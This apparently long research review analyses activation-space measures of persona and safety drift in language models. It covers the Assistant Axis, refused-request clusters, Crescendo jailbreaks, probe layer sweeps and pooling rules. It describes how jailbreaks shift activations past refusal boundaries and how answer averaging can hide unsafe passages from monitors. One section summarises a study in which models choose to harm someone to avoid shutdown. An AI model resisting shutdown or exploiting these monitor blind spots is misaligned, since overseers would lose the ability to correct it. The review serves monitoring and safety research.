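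Almost none of those 912,000 responses show the model's default behavior. Role prompts produced 330,000 of them, and prompts telling the model to show or avoid one of 240 traits produced another 576,000 (2,400 per trait), which leaves 6,000. The percentiles therefore mostly describe responses to role and trait prompts, and the assistant's own range is a small part of what they cover.

Lu and colleagues place the average default response at roughly the 25th percentile of this group, probably counting from the Assistant end. About a quarter of the group would then have scored as more Assistant-like than the average default response, which fits the earlier finding that the default assistant sits at the extreme Assistant end. Counting from the other end would contradict that finding, because the percentile should then be high. An appendix also describes the 1st percentile as a stricter cap than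 the 25th. The cap sets a minimum score, so a stricter cap must be higher, and the 1st percentile is higher than the 25th only when counting from the Assistant end.

Whichever way the percentiles run, the floor is close to the average default response. If the projections of ordinary replies are roughly symmetric around their average, about half of those replies fall below the floor, which would make it useless for detecting outliers. A limit for that purpose would be in the tail, where perhaps one ordinary reply in a hundred would cross it. Lu and colleagues can set the floor this high because raising an ordinary reply's projection to the average apparently does little damage.

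The edge of the region also depends on the direction used to measure it. When Lu and colleagues replaced the axis with the first principal component of the roles, the 1st percentile worked better for Qwen than the 25th. They were tuning an intervention, so it made sense to pick the limit that worked best, but that limit is weak evidence about where the influence of safety training stops.

### What the Assistant region leaves out

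Lu and colleagues expect that their list of roles is incomplete and that their prompts elicit the roles imperfectly. Both problems affect the axis directly. For example, adding a hundred villain roles to the list would shift the role average and tilt the axis. They also elicited every role with a system prompt and a single question, so the calibration data contain no personas that emerged gradually over many turns, even though they later use the axis to measure that kind of change.

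The subtraction removes whatever the default assistant and the characters have in common, which is a less obvious drawback. *Many Are My Names* suggests that they share a lot. The study compared the default assistant in Google's Gemma 3 4B with four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog). It used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few active "features" from many thousands of learned directions. Features that induce the assistant's typical behavior were active, on average, in 82% of default samples and 57% of role-playing samples. One of them, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every character. Characters in stories that the model wrote largely lacked these features.

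This evidence suggests that a role-playing model is still partly the assistant. A feature cancels out of the Assistant Axis to the extent that it is equally strong in both conditions, even if safety training shaped it. A conversation that weakened such a feature might barely change the projection onto the axis. The study covers only four characters and emotional conversations in English, though its main findings also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

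A one-sided limit on a straight axis also fits the persona data only partly. On the nine other leading components, the default average lay well inside the range of the roles, so a model could move away from its usual position in either direction without crossing the limit. All the persona components together explain at most about a third of the variation in ordinary replies, so a limit on one direction leaves most of that variation unrestricted.

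The axis may also be limited by language, because Lu and colleagues built it in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) points out that this left open whether the axis has the same geometry and calibration in other languages. According to the same paper, models' internal representations are partly shared across languages and partly specific to each one. A conversation in Chinese could therefore score low on the English axis partly because the axis points in the wrong direction for Chinese. Researchers would need to recalibrate the axis and its floor for each language, or at least check them.

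All three of Lu and colleagues' models are also dense transformers without reasoning training (Qwen 3 can reason before it answers, but they switched that mode off). A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before its reply, and a researcher would have to decide whether to include them in the average. *ContextEcho* found persona drift in the writing of both reasoning and non-reasoning models, and whether a model was a reasoning model did not by itself predict the size of the drift. This makes it unlikely that reasoning training eliminates the drift, but it does not establish whether reasoning models have a comparable Assistant Axis.

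### The cluster of refused requests

Gao and colleagues build their reference set from 8,556 harmful requests that should trigger a refusal. The requests come from both RedEval and AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions. For comparison, they added 20,000 harmless instructions and 3,951 jailbreak prompts, made by applying seven attack methods to AdvBench requests. Their main model is Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer chat model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama. They represent each of the 32,507 prompts by the activation at its last token.

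Gao and colleagues then drew two-dimensional maps of the activations at every layer. The harmful requests clustered in one area, which partly overlapped with the harmless ones. The jailbreaks mostly formed separate groups outside that area. They propose that the model treats a request as harmful when its activation falls inside a closed boundary around the harmful cluster, and that a jailbreak works by moving the activation outside that boundary.

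Gao and colleagues reject the simpler hypothesis that the region is a half-space, partly because no straight line on their maps separated harmful from harmless requests. They also found that shifting a harmful activation far enough in a random direction weakened refusals, which fits a boundary that surrounds the cluster on all sides. A flat boundary explains this result less well, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction is almost parallel to any given plane.

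The maps are the weaker argument because two groups can overlap in two dimensions and still be cleanly separable in 4,096, just as crowds on different floors of a building overlap on a street map. Gao and colleagues chose multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to preserve the distances between points, because they consider PCA suited to groups that a straight line can separate. But classical multidimensional scaling with ordinary (Euclidean) distances produces the same map as PCA. The overlap may therefore show only that the difference between harmful and harmless requests isn't among the largest differences in the data.

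One measurement in the full activation space used a ball containing 80% of the activations from harmful requests. For each type of jailbreak, fewer than 40% fell inside the ball. The ball leaves out a fifth of the harmful requests by design, so the fair baseline for comparison is 80%, and the gap is still large.

The gap is harder to interpret as a distance, because high-dimensional data form a thin shell around their mean. For an idealized reference set with 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance, a second group whose distances from the center had the same spread but were typically only 1.2% greater would have just 40% of its members inside the ball. Real activations vary far less evenly, so the actual difference is probably larger, but the share inside a ball isn't enough to determine how much larger. Gao and colleagues also don't report the share of harmless instructions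 inside the same ball, which would help in interpreting the gap.

Some of the jailbreaks append strings of odd characters, and one draws words in ASCII art. Such text would probably move the activations even if the request were harmless. Attaching the same strings to harmless requests would show how much of the movement comes from the unusual text and how much from a loss of the harmfulness signal.

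### How conclusions changed with larger samples

Gao and colleagues collected so many prompts because earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions using around 100 or fewer of each type. They repeated three of those analyses with more data, and the results changed each time.

A study by He and colleagues had mapped 100 prompts of each type. A straight line separated harmful from harmless prompts, and most jailbreaks lay on the harmless side. When Gao and colleagues used 5,000 harmful and harmless prompts, a straight line no longer separated the two groups, and half of the jailbreaks lined up with the harmful prompts. Zhao, Dou and Huang had found jailbreaks close to the harmless prompts, with 60 prompts of each type. With 500 of each, the jailbreaks lay away from both groups. Shen and colleagues had placed jailbreaks between the two groups. At layer 14, 60 prompts of each type gave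 the same result, but with 500 of each, the jailbreaks clustered on the harmful side.

The same small studies disagreed about which layers are essential. Zhou and colleagues named the low and middle layers, He and colleagues the low layers, and Li, Zheng and Huang the deep layers. In Gao and colleagues' full sample, jailbreak activations had already shifted in the low layers and stayed shifted through the last layer, with the largest shift in the low and middle layers. This contradicts the idea that jailbreaks take effect only halfway through the model.

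Sample size can't explain the whole dispute. Li, Zheng and Huang measured the strength of a particular safety pattern, while Zhou and colleagues looked at the words that activations produce when decoded early, so their findings about layers could differ even with unlimited data. The three enlarged maps also differ. One shows the jailbreaks half among the harmful prompts, another shows them away from both groups, and the third shows them on the harmful side, which fits awkwardly with the claim that jailbreaks leave the harmful area. The maps come from different methods and layers, and Gao and colleagues say that t-SNE, the method behind the layer 14 map, distorts the overall arrangement of the data. The safest conclusion is that a pattern in a map of 60 or 100 prompts may disappear when researchers add more.

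Their own sample is also uneven across attack methods. AdvPrompter supplied 1,872 of the 3,951 jailbreaks, while PAIR supplied only 110. A conclusion about PAIR alone would rest on about as many prompts as the studies they criticize used.

The refused-request cluster has two more weaknesses as a reference region for drift. Vicuna had no safety training beyond what it inherited, and Gao and colleagues note that weakly aligned models have unclear safety boundaries. The researchers also tested only single requests, so their data don't show where an ordinary tenth message would fall. Anyone using this region to monitor a long conversation would therefore have no baseline.

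### The same answer with more or less history

Activations change during a conversation both because the text is new and because the history behind it is longer. To separate these effects, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft took the final, harmful answer from a successful attack and ran it through the model several times, first with only the message that prompted it, then with one earlier exchange, then two, and so on up to the full conversation. The answer's tokens are identical in every run, so any change in their activations must come from the context.

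The attack, Crescendo, begins with harmless questions and builds on the model's replies until the model produces something it would refuse if asked directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it against Llama 3 8B and against a version hardened with "circuit breakers", a form of training that pushes the activations of harmful text toward a right angle with their original direction. In the original model, they used activations from the last layer, 31, because harmful and harmless text generally separate better in later layers. In the hardened model, they used layer 20, where the training had inserted the circuit breakers.

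One study used 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful exchanges as reference examples, each with a single request and a single answer. It trained small neural networks as probes to tell from one token's activation which set the token came from. On held-out tokens, the probes were right 99.7% of the time for the original model and 99.9% for the hardened one.

Bullwinkel and colleagues applied the probes to five attacks. In both models, the share of the answer's tokens that the probe classed as harmful tended to fall as the conversation history grew. Most of the fall usually came with the first added exchange, though one attack was an exception. With the full conversation included, the activations of a plainly harmful answer lay closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the harmful share rose again. Their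 explanation is that no single message in the attack looks harmful, so the model stays in a benign region and never refuses.

### Whether single-turn probes work on long conversations

The near-perfect accuracies are less impressive than they look. Bullwinkel and colleagues split the data at random by token, so tokens from the same answer could appear in both the training and test sets. A probe can then do well partly by recognizing the answer. Each token's label also comes from its dataset, so any consistent difference in topic or style between the two datasets would help the probe. The task is even easier for the hardened model, because its circuit-breaker training used these same datasets and, by design, pushed their activations apart.

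None of the probe's training examples contained earlier turns, and the largest fall tends to come when a single exchange first becomes a conversation. The probe might therefore be reacting to the presence of earlier turns rather than to a change in how the model represents harm.

An experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues partly addresses this objection. They pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, which removed the markers that label the assistant's turns, and the results were nearly identical. The chat format is therefore not responsible, but length and position might be. A good test would place a harmless conversation of the same length, on an unrelated subject, before the same harmful answer. If the harmful share fell just as much, the Crescendo messages would have no special role.

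Another experiment hid the model's earlier replies while it generated the final answer. This raised the share of tokens classed as harmful in some attacks but made little difference in others, so the part of the history that matters seems to vary by attack.

All five conversations are also successful attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues carried them out by hand because the model-generated scores for their automated attacks didn't always match their definition of success. The automated attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the hardened one, so many failed. If the final requests in those failed attacks had stayed in the harmful region, that would considerably strengthen the explanation. Without failed attacks for comparison, the experiment can't link the position of the activations to the outcome.

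Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know to what extent the probes capture the model's own representation of harmfulness. Context certainly moved the activations, since nothing else changed. The conclusion that they moved toward harmlessness is less certain, because it depends on a probe working well on a kind of input it was never trained on.

### When distance means danger

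The table sets out how to read a large distance under each definition.

| Reference set | Activation used | Harmful request, far from the set | Harmless request, far from the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant replies (Lu and colleagues) | Average over the reply | Warning sign | Possible warning sign, or innocent role-play |
| Refused harmful requests (Gao and colleagues) | Last token of the input | Warning sign | Normal |
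| Harmless answers (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Each token of the answer | Harm probably recognized | Possible needless refusal |

The results of Gao and colleagues and of Bullwinkel and colleagues are compatible, despite their opposite signs. In both, harmful content gets through when its activations no longer resemble those of content the model recognizes as harmful. Many of Gao and colleagues' jailbreaks ended up in areas separate from both harmful and harmless prompts, while Bullwinkel and colleagues' Crescendo answers moved toward the harmless examples. The difference may come from the attacks, since a polite series of questions resembles ordinary use far more than a string of optimized nonsense does. If so, a detector that flags anything unfamiliar could catch the optimized strings but miss the Crescendo conversations.

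The conflict between Lu and colleagues' findings and those of Bullwinkel and colleagues is more serious, because their reference sets are similar. Both sets consist largely of a model's usual answers to unobjectionable questions. Yet closeness to the set is reassuring in Lu and colleagues' work, while it accompanies failure in Bullwinkel and colleagues' Crescendo experiment.

A plausible reason is that the two studies deal with different failures. In the emotional conversations that Lu and colleagues describe, the model's manner changes from that of a careful assistant to that of a devoted companion. In a Crescendo attack, the manner can stay the same while the content becomes dangerous. Lu and colleagues found that technical questions and practical how-to requests keep a model at the Assistant end of the axis. A Crescendo attack can consist mostly of such requests, so the model's projection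 might stay high until the harmful answer. Neither group tested this, but testing it on the five conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues published would take little work.

One of Lu and colleagues' own examples also shows that a model can fail to refuse a harmful request even when its projection looks normal. They used a jailbreak to make Qwen play a criminal character, and its projection dropped. After several requests for explanations, the projection returned to the Assistant range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, after going along with every earlier one.

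Readers can interpret a distance from refused requests or from harmless answers only if they already know whether the request is harmful. The same activations are an unreliable basis for judging this, because the jailbreak has changed them. A separate model could judge the request from its text, although a Crescendo attack is designed so that each message looks harmless on its own.

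## Tests across layers and token positions

A drift score depends on which layer and tokens the researcher reads, so both choices need justification. Researchers often justify the choice of layer with a sweep across layers.

### How a layer sweep works

In a layer sweep, a researcher repeats one measurement at every layer. Typically, the researcher runs two groups of prompts through the model, such as harmful and harmless requests, and saves the activation at the same token position from each layer. The researcher then fits a separate direction or probe at each layer, plots the results against depth, and uses the curve to pick a layer.

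One criterion is the separation between the group means. Raw distance is a poor guide because activations are larger at some layers than at others, so a better measure divides by the spread:

$$d' = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}.$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average projections of the two groups, and $s$ is the standard deviation within them. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) instead use the cosine between the groups' activations and keep the 10% of layers where it is lowest. They found abnormally high cosines in Gemma 2 27B, which they think could make a good refusal direction hard to extract. But a few very large coordinates shared by both groups could produce such cosines even if the groups were easy to tell apart.

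Another criterion is how well a probe sorts examples it wasn't trained on, usually measured by AUROC. This works badly when the task is too easy, because AUROC barely rises near its maximum even if the separation keeps growing. For two Gaussian groups with equal spread, a $d'$ of 3 gives an AUROC of 0.983 and a $d'$ of 5 gives 0.9998. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that many public safety datasets have this problem. On 14 of them, they trained a simple classifier that uses only the words and short phrases in a text, and it scored between 0.70 and 1.00. A layer sweep on such data may mostly find the layers where vocabulary is easiest to read. Wu and Wei therefore built their own datasets from pairs that differ in only a few words. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer produces passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless one is about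 "stage money" notes.

A researcher can also choose a layer by testing how the direction changes the model's behavior. Arditi and colleagues compute a candidate direction for each combination of layer and template token after the instruction. A model with 80 layers and five such tokens would have 400 candidates. Among these, they look for one that stops refusals when erased and causes them when added, but otherwise changes little.

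Arditi and colleagues detect refusals by typical opening words such as "I", which would also count "I can do that!" as a refusal. Siu and colleagues use activations instead of the output. They add a candidate direction to harmless prompts and check whether the activations come to resemble those of harmful ones, then erase it from harmful prompts and check for the reverse. Both methods favor directions that steer well, but the best layer for steering may not be the best layer for a monitor.

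### Why the best layer's score is too high

Choosing the layer with the largest separation and then reporting that separation is circular, because some of the separation is due to chance and the search favors layers where chance increased it.

The effect is extreme if the researcher also fits the direction on the same prompts. Suppose two groups of 50 prompts come from the same distribution, with 4,096 independent coordinates of equal variance. There is nothing to find. But the difference between the two sample means, measured on those same prompts, will typically separate them by

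$$d' \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 4096}{50}} \approx 12.8.$$

New prompts would show no separation along that direction.

Testing on new prompts fixes that problem but doesn't correct for picking the best-scoring layer. With 50 new prompts per group and no real difference between the groups, the AUROC at any one layer varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058. The highest AUROC among 80 independent layers would average about 0.64, and searching over five token positions as well would raise this to about 0.67. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but a reader can't tell how much smaller from the highest score alone.

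The remedy is to use separate prompts for each step. Siu and colleagues fit directions on 180 prompts of each kind, choose among them on another 100, and report results on a test set of 512. They also remove prompts that appear in more than one set. Wu and Wei split their factual statements more strictly, keeping all statements of the same type, such as birthplaces, on the same side. Otherwise a probe could pass the test by learning wording specific to one sentence template.

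Large test sets also reduce the inflation that comes from reporting the best layer. With 36,000 test examples, the size Wu and Wei use for their main results, picking the best of 80 layers would raise a chance-level AUROC by less than 0.01.

Some researchers fix the layer in advance. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) sets its layers at 36%, 62.5% and 75% of the model's depth. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer at 44% of depth, then tested ten depths and found that their choice was within 0.004 AUROC of the best layer in each of three models. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a study of models threatened with shutdown, Lu, Fang and colleagues took layer 20 from earlier work on persona vectors and checked the layers next to it. A layer chosen from earlier work can't overfit the new data, but it may work poorly for the new model.

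### Which layers the studies chose

Wu and Wei ran an unusually complete sweep. They tested probes at every layer of seven pretrained Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, using 100,000 labeled statements and the last token of the prompt. The best layer was 16 of 24 in the smallest model and 64 of 80 in the largest, and it fell between 64% and 80% of depth in all seven. Probes at the first layer performed close to chance.

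Using the best layer instead of the last one raised AUROC by 0.084 in the smallest model but by only 0.018 in the largest.

These numbers come from tests of truth, such as whether a named person served in the army or the marines. Wu and Wei also built datasets for harmful requests, jailbreaks and other safety problems, but they ran this sweep only on truth and only on models without post-training. The range of 64 to 80% of depth therefore doesn't show where safety is represented.

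| Study | Model | What the probe or direction measures | Layer, as share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wei | Qwen2.5, seven sizes | Truth | 64–80% |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B | Truth and sentiment | About 44% |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | High-stakes situations | 39% (31 of 80) |
| Guan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | Harmful answers | 75% (48 of 64) |

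The last two rows are more closely related to safety. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, look for conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical advice, though these conversations can be perfectly safe. They chose layer 31 by cross-validation, which rotates the examples held out for testing, but used an early version of their probe. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, detect harmful answers directly.

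The studies differ in model, concept and tokens, so we can't tell which of these explains the spread from 39% to 80%. Sadeghi and Becker's sweep suggests that the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range, in which case two studies could choose distant layers and both be right. The dispute over which layers matter for jailbreaks, which Gao and colleagues traced partly to small samples, is another reason to publish the whole curve.

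Liu and colleagues average scores over eight layers instead of relying on one. They choose the layers where jailbreak activations lie deepest inside the malicious region, measured by how large a change would be needed to move them out of it. Averaging makes the result less sensitive to a poor choice of any one layer, but they still need separate data to select the eight.

### What the request and the template tokens carry

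Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token before the answer. Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't show whether a cluster of activations reflects harmfulness or refusal. The researchers therefore looked at harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused.

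Activations for accepted harmful requests tended to lie near those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but near those for other accepted requests at the last template token. Refused harmless requests lay near other harmless requests at the first position and near other refused requests at the second. Activations thus seem to cluster by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by whether the model will refuse just before the answer. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that a model may stop refusing a prompt when they delete the marker that closes the instruction.

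Clusters alone don't show that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, and adding either one to a harmless request can make the model refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model a question for which harmfulness and refusal would lead to opposite answers: whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

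*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated this test with mixed results. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of replies. In Llama 3.1 8B, an initial 23% did not hold up when the steering was matched in size and compared with a random direction, so the causal evidence from this replication comes from Qwen.

The two directions are nearly perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues reported a cosine of about 0.1 between them in Llama 2, and Reblitz-Richardson reported 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. At a cosine of 0.16, only 2.6% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. But 0.16 is still several times the cosine expected between random directions spread evenly over thousands of dimensions.

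But activations just before the answer don't spread evenly. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how many directions carry substantial variance there with the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^4},$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation along principal axis $i$. If $k$ axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is $k$. It was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models, compared with more than 33 at content tokens in the three models with a reported comparison. With so few effective dimensions, unrelated directions can easily have large cosines. In three of the models, a cosine had to exceed 0.41 to 0.51 to stand out from random directions with the same covariance. A low cosine at this position means that the study detected no overlap, which is weaker than showing that the model keeps two things apart.

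The near-perpendicularity also depends on taking the two directions from different token positions. When Reblitz-Richardson computed both the harmfulness and refusal directions at the instruction token in GPT-OSS, their cosine was 0.977. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the large overlap between the harmful requests and the refused requests. Within the model's written reasoning, the cosine was 0.57, or 0.49 after standardizing the coordinates. So a researcher who contrasts refused with accepted requests at the instruction token may get a harmfulness direction and call it a refusal direction.

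The choice of token position affects drift measurements most for jailbreaks that suppress the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. A monitor at the end of the request would still flag those prompts, while one at the last template token would measure a shift toward accepted requests. *HARC* (2026) tries to prevent this mismatch by training models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions at both prompt and response tokens.

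Reducing dimensions before computing a distance is also risky at the template tokens. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, Reblitz-Richardson found the refusal direction among the tenth of directions with the least variance, so keeping only the top principal components would probably discard it.

### What the answer's tokens carry

*Survive at All Costs* shows why activations from the response are hard to interpret. In its main test, a model chooses between accepting shutdown and harming someone to prevent it. The researchers projected activations onto a self-preservation direction, at the last prompt token and averaged over the response. They report that the average over the response was higher when the model chose the harmful option.

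That average includes the words of the harmful choice, so a model that merely copied the same words might score just as high. A difference at the last prompt token would be stronger evidence of a state that came before the choice, because the model computes that activation before it writes the answer. But the same prompt always gives the same activation there, so any difference would be between prompts, and the scenarios themselves might explain it.

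Averaging has a simpler problem, which is that it can hide a short passage. Suppose a probe gives every ordinary token a score of 0 and every token in an unsafe passage a score of 4. The passage is 20 tokens long and comes in the middle of the answer. In a 40-token answer, the mean is 2. In a 400-token answer, it is

$$\frac{20 \times 4 + 380 \times 0}{400} = 0.2.$$

If the means of safe answers vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold that flags 1% of them would be about 0.47. The long answer would pass even though a twentieth of it is unsafe.

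The last token scores 0 in both answers, so its score does not detect the unsafe passage. The maximum score is 4 in both, but a single word can raise it. If "kill" scores 5 in harmless advice about stopping a computer program, that advice has a higher maximum than the unsafe answer. The highest rolling mean over 20 consecutive tokens separates the two, at 4 for the unsafe passage and 0.25 for the stray word.

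Another option is to weight each token by its own score. With weights proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, the 400-token answer gets about 3.0. An attention probe instead learns its weights from labeled examples, so it can learn to ignore misleading words if the training data contain enough of them.

Averaging the activations before projecting them gives the same result as averaging the projection scores, because projection is linear. The order can matter a lot for distances. If two tokens' activations lie 6 units from the reference mean in opposite directions, their average distance is 6, but their average activation is at a distance of 0.

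Reply length can also distort distances. If token activations varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, the averages of 25-token replies would have a standard deviation of 0.2, and those of 400-token replies 0.05. Compared with a reference set of long replies, an ordinary short reply would look like an outlier. Tokens in real text are far from independent, so the effect is weaker, but a conversation in which replies get shorter could still appear to drift. Taking the maximum over tokens instead of the average biases the measure toward longer replies, since adding tokens can raise the maximum but never lower it. Researchers need a reference set of replies with similar lengths, pooled in the same way as the replies being tested.

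### Measured differences between pooling rules

Guan and colleagues compared four rules on answers by Qwen2.5 32B, using probes trained to recognize harmful answers. They first scored complete answers, then scored each answer as the model generated it.

| Pooling rule | AUROC, complete answer | Harmful answers caught during generation | Median point of detection | Safe answers with a false alarm |
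|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% of the answer | 8.1% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Rolling mean | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Learned weights (attention) | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |

On complete answers, the rules are within 0.017 of each other, and the plain mean does best. During generation, the rolling mean catches slightly more harmful answers than the plain mean, in about half the time and with far fewer false alarms. The last-token rule does much worse during generation than on complete answers. One likely reason is that the final token of a finished answer can reflect the whole answer, while a token in mid-sentence may mostly reflect the nearby wording.

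The detection points include only the answers each rule caught, so they can make a rule look fast when it catches only the obvious cases.

The best rule also depends on the concept. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules on high-stakes conversations, and the last token did consistently poorly. Learned weights, score-based weights and the plain mean did best, with small differences among them. They suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. The maximum and the rolling mean did nearly as well on one set of medical texts, where a few specific words may be enough.

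Sadeghi and Becker found the opposite ranking for truth and sentiment, which are not safety concepts, with the last token outperforming the maximum in all three of their models. A short factual statement can be judged only once it is complete, so the relevant information would naturally be at its last token.

The number of labeled examples can also reverse the ranking. Wu and Wei compared the last token with the mean and with learned weights over the last 64 positions, again for truth. With 100 labels, the last token's AUROC was 0.028 to 0.065 higher than that of learned weights, but with 10,000 labels it was 0.025 to 0.046 lower. A team with only 100 labeled conversations should therefore probably not adopt a pooling rule that was chosen using 10,000.

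### Following the answer token by token

Liu and colleagues plot the contrastive score, which compares an activation's distances from a benign and a malicious class, for each new token of a jailbroken answer. The activations often overlap with the benign region at the end of the prompt, then move toward the malicious region as the model writes. The score crossed the threshold almost immediately in Vicuna 7B, but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama 2 7B.

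Scores for single tokens are noisy, so Liu and colleagues smooth them. They average the scores of the latest eight tokens at each of the eight layers, leaving out extreme values. They then average across the layers and combine the result with the previous score, so the influence of older tokens gradually decreases. The system raises an alarm only after three consecutive scores above the threshold. It intervened after about 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, and after about 86 for DeepInception, an attack that uses nested fictional scenes.

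Smoothing scores across tokens reduces false alarms but slows detection. One of Wu and Wei's probes weights each new token's score by 2/17 and the previous average by 15/17. If the token scores jump from 0 to 4 and stay there, the average takes six tokens to pass 2 and is still below 3.5 after 16.

The trajectories show that jailbreaks can be easier to recognize from the answer than from the prompt. They are weaker evidence that the model first leaves a safe region and then misbehaves, because by the time the score rises, the model may already be writing harmful instructions, which the activations partly encode. Liu and colleagues compare the trajectories with those of benign answers, which controls for the effect of switching from reading to writing. A stricter control would be a safe answer on the same dangerous subject, such as a detailed explanation of why a procedure is illegal.

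Liu and colleagues' result is also somewhat at odds with that of Bullwinkel and colleagues, who found that a harmful answer can look more harmless when the full conversation precedes it. Most of the 12 attacks Liu and colleagues tested use a single prompt, which may partly explain the difference. It can't fully explain it, because their system also stopped most attempts with ActorAttack, which takes several turns. The two groups also used different layers, reference sets and scores, and nobody seems to have run both methods on the same conversations.

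Activations measured before, during and after an answer support different conclusions. An average over a finished turn is enough to describe where the turn ended up. A monitor meant to stop a harmful answer has to work on partial text. Drift can cause the harm only if it comes before the first unsafe token, so the last template token is more informative about causation than any token in the answer.

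### Readable information that the model may not use

A sweep across layers finds where a researcher can read information from the activations, but the model may not use the information at those layers to produce the behavior being studied. Each layer adds to the same running total, so information can remain readable many layers after it has affected the decision.

Reblitz-Richardson used patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another, on pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in activations from the harmless request at layers 8 to 14 weakened the refusal signal. Doing so at layer 16 had no clear effect (a change of −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.084 to 0.052), though copying in activations from the harmful request there still strengthened the signal by 0.142. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the refusal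 is determined before layer 16. A probe at that layer might detect harmfulness very well, but removing the harmfulness there would be too late to prevent the refusal.

A probe could read moral content from OLMo 3's activations with 100% accuracy at every stage of training that Reblitz-Richardson checked. But patching only 16 directions associated with moral content reproduced 66% of the full patch's effect on the model's moral judgments and 24% of its effect on refusal. The test used 42 pairs, so the gap is only suggestive. If it holds up, a drift score based on those directions could fall a long way while the model kept refusing as before. Finding the layers where capping works therefore requires intervention experiments, because a probe's accuracy can't identify them.

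## Correlations between drift and unsafe behavior

Intervention experiments take a lot of work, so much of the published evidence linking drift to unsafe behavior is correlational. Researchers measure where a model's activations lie, score its answers for harm, and check whether the two vary together. The meaning of a correlation depends on whether researchers compare different models, different prompts given to one model, or different turns of one conversation.

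### Harmful requests after a role-play turn

Lu and colleagues tested the Assistant Axis with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, a system prompt gave the model one of 275 roles, and the user asked one of 10 questions unrelated to the role. In the second turn, the user made a harmful request, such as asking how to carry out a ransomware attack. They tried 440 harmful requests after each of the 2,750 first turns, for a total of 1.21 million conversations. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. Its judgments matched a human reviewer's on 91.6% of a sample of 200 answers.

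Each first turn produced two numbers: the projection of the model's reply onto the axis, and the share of the 440 requests that then got a harmful answer. Harmful answers were more common after replies further from the Assistant end, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. A linear fit therefore accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance in the share of harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues read the activations while the model was answering a harmless question, before it received the harmful request. This timing is a strength because the words of a harmful answer can't have influenced the score.

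Much of the remaining variance probably comes from differences in the roles' moral character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. The axis measures how much a role resembles the Assistant, not how wicked it is. At the Assistant end, however, harmful answers were very rare.

Distance may therefore limit how harmful the answers can be without determining how harmful they are. Suppose that roles are spread evenly over distances from 0 to 1, that half of them are harmless at any distance, and that the other half have a harm rate equal to their distance. The correlation over all roles would be 0.45, near the middle of the reported range, even though distance predicts harm perfectly for half the roles and is unrelated to it for the rest. If the real data look like this, a reply near the Assistant end is unlikely to be harmful,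 but a distant reply is hard to judge without knowing the role.

The same correlation could arise even if distance did not affect harm, because the role's system prompt is still in the context when the harmful request arrives. An instruction to act as a demon could lower the projection in the first turn and separately produce a harmful answer in the second.

### Ten first turns for every role

The 2,750 first turns are not independent observations, because each role accounts for ten of them. If the demon has a low projection and a high harm rate on one question, it will probably have both on the other nine. For $n$ observations in groups of $m$, statisticians often estimate the effective sample size as

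$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar the members of a group are. If the ten turns of each role were identical ($\rho = 1$), the effective sample size would be 275. A correlation of 0.45 would then have a margin of error of about 0.09 instead of 0.03. That is still clearly above zero, so the grouping makes the correlation less precise but doesn't explain it away.

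The grouping matters more for interpretation. A correlation over all 2,750 turns mixes differences between roles with differences between the ten turns of each role, and only comparisons within a role keep its instructions constant. If the demon turns with the lowest projections also had the highest harm rates, that would be better evidence that position matters beyond the role. If the correlation disappeared within roles, the projection might be little more than an indirect way of identifying the role. Lu and colleagues could check this with their existing data.

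### Conversation topics and the Assistant Axis

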